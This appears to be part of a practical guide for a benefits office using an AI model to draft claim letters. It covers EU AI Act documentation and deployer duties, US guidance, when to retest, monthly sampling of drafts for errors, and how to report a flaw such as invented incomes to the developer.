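Article 53 of the EU AI Act is its most useful provision for a builder. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, companies that provide general-purpose models must supply documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give the builder a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

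The Act sets out the minimum contents in an annex. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, licence, maximum input length, and information about its training and testing data. It doesn't list test scores or error rates. The developer has to include evaluation results in a separate file for regulators, which Article 53 doesn't entitle the builder to see. A builder can argue that understanding a limitation requires knowing roughly how often it occurs, but the developer can reply that it has supplied everything on the list.

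These duties have applied since August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A European benefits office that wrote its own harness would probably qualify as a builder, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The office would then have a provider's duties as well as the right to the documentation.

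A 2026 amendment, part of the Omnibus package, comes closer to requiring a record of weaknesses. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers cases such as an organisation turning someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then, where relevant, tell the organisation about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check for such a term before signing.

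Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, and mostly gives them duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
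- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

A deployer can cite these duties when asking the vendor for clear instructions and access to logs. The Omnibus postponed Article 26 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products or safety components of products. A model that helps decide who receives a benefit would probably fall under the 2027 date. A model that only drafts the text of a decision a caseworker has already made might not be high-risk.

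**US federal memoranda.** Two White House memoranda issued in April 2025 cover federal agencies' use of AI (M-25-21) and their buying of it (M-25-22). M-25-21 refers to continuous monitoring. Both are addressed to federal agencies, so a city office has no rights under them, but it can borrow their terms for its own contract.

**US bank guidance.** In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the main guidance that banks had used since 2011 to check models they buy from vendors. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains that the new guidance covers the validation of vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable. A bank can cite it when asking how a vendor validated a credit-scoring model, but it doesn't cover a generative model that drafts letters.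 The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to govern the excluded models themselves.

An American benefits office therefore has to rely mainly on its contract. It can ask for a list of known weaknesses, notice before the vendor changes or retires a version, the right to keep logs, and any correction to the test results in the vendor's sales material. It can also ask for the Article 53 documentation. A developer that offers the model in Europe should already have written it, so sharing it should take little work.

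### When to test again

*Audit Cards* advises evaluators to state what would make their results obsolete, such as further training of the model, changed components or a new context of use. The office can do the same for its own tests. Most changes affect only some entries, so it rarely has to repeat everything.

| Event | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retires the version in use | Repeats the whole local test, including the added cases |
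| The office changes its instructions, search tool or reasoning setting | Reruns the files without payslips and a sample of ordinary ones |
| The vendor changes the safeguards | Reruns the files that mention violence or illness |
| The evaluator corrects its report | Rereads the entries that cite it; usually needs no new test |
| The benefits rules change | Tests letters that depend on the new rule |
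| A seriously wrong letter reaches a claimant | Tests similar files, and asks why the reviewer missed it |

Retirement is the hardest of these events to handle because the office can't keep using the old version if the new one fails. The office needs enough notice to finish testing, and enough staff who can still write letters without the model.

Some changes happen without an announcement, so the office also has to monitor the model in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. The two that matter most to the benefits office are whether the system still works as intended and how people interact with it. The other four are whether the service is stable, security, compliance, and effects on society at large.

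Their report mainly lists unsolved problems. Workshop participants wanted agreed thresholds for taking action, and some didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly. The correct answers needed to check a system's work often arrive late or never. The benefits office has this problem too, because it may learn of a wrong denial only if the claimant appeals. Waiting for feedback won't solve the problem, and one participant expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy.

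It is better for the office to take a random sample of 50 drafts each month, along with the letters that staff eventually sent, and have another caseworker grade both. The drafts show whether the model has changed, and the letters show whether reviewers are still catching errors. If 14% of drafts are normally wrong, the sample will contain about 7 wrong drafts. The office could decide in advance to investigate if it finds 12 or more, which would happen by chance in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 28%, the office would have about a 78% chance of noticing in the first month. At 15 minutes per draft, the grading takes about 12 hours a month, plus some time for the letters.

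### Reporting a flaw

When the office finds a weakness like the invented incomes, the developer may be able to fix it and other users may need a warning. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that no central body collects such reports and that there is no infrastructure for collective action on serious flaws. Public incident databases exist, including one run by the OECD, but each has its own criteria. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security hole.

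The office therefore has to send its report to each party separately. The developer comes first, through its security contact if someone could exploit the flaw and otherwise through customer support. If another company supplies the harness or the service, it needs a copy too, since the fault may be there. A useful report contains enough detail for someone else to reproduce the problem:

> We removed the decisive payslip from 30 claim files. In 9 of them, the model stated an income that appears nowhere in the file when it should have asked for the payslip. We used the version named below at the medium reasoning setting, with our own search tool and the attached instructions. We also attach three invented files that produce the same error, with the drafts and the times of the requests. Can you reproduce this, and do you plan to fix it?

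The example files should be entirely invented. Logs may contain personal data that the office can't legally share, and changing the names may not be enough if the circumstances of a claim are unusual.

The model's invented incomes don't make the 88% score wrong, because none of the 250 tasks covered missing documents, but the office can suggest that the evaluator add such tasks. If a caseworker finds a wrong answer in the answer key, the office should ask the evaluator to correct it and rescore the model. *Audit Cards* recommends that evaluation reports include contact details and a way to submit corrections, and a report with neither is a bad sign.

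The office should note in the entry when it reported the flaw and what reply it received. It should keep the precaution until it has tested the fix itself.

### Keeping the record from becoming paperwork

People can easily complete a record like this before the purchase and never open it again. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that compliance had become very burdensome, and one asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many failures. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, makes a similar point about Article 26. It says an organisation should be able to show how it uses, monitors and logs each system and passes on problems, which is harder than reciting the law.

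One safeguard is to keep the record short. Ten entries that caseworkers know are better than 80 copied from a system card. If an entry doesn't change what anyone does, the office can move it to an appendix.

The office can also build each precaution into the work itself. If the software doesn't send a file to the model until a caseworker has ticked off the documents, nobody has to remember the rule. People can still tick boxes without looking, so the office should occasionally remove a payslip from a test file and see whether anyone notices.

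If managers judge caseworkers by the number of letters they clear, the caseworkers will skim, and if managers count corrections instead, they will get trivial ones, such as changed commas. The share of planted errors that caseworkers catch is harder to game, provided the errors vary and resemble real ones.

The approval should also expire. If the head of benefits accepts the risks for three months, the trial should end then unless somebody reviews the monthly samples, writes down what has changed since the last signature, and signs again. If no changes have been recorded after a year of new model versions and hundreds of graded drafts, probably nobody has been using the record.

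Recording weaknesses and setting conditions of use takes time that a small office could spend testing more letters. Before the first test, there is little to record, so the time is better spent on testing. Once the office has found a serious weakness, making sure that somebody checks for the payslip will protect claimants more than grading another 20 letters.
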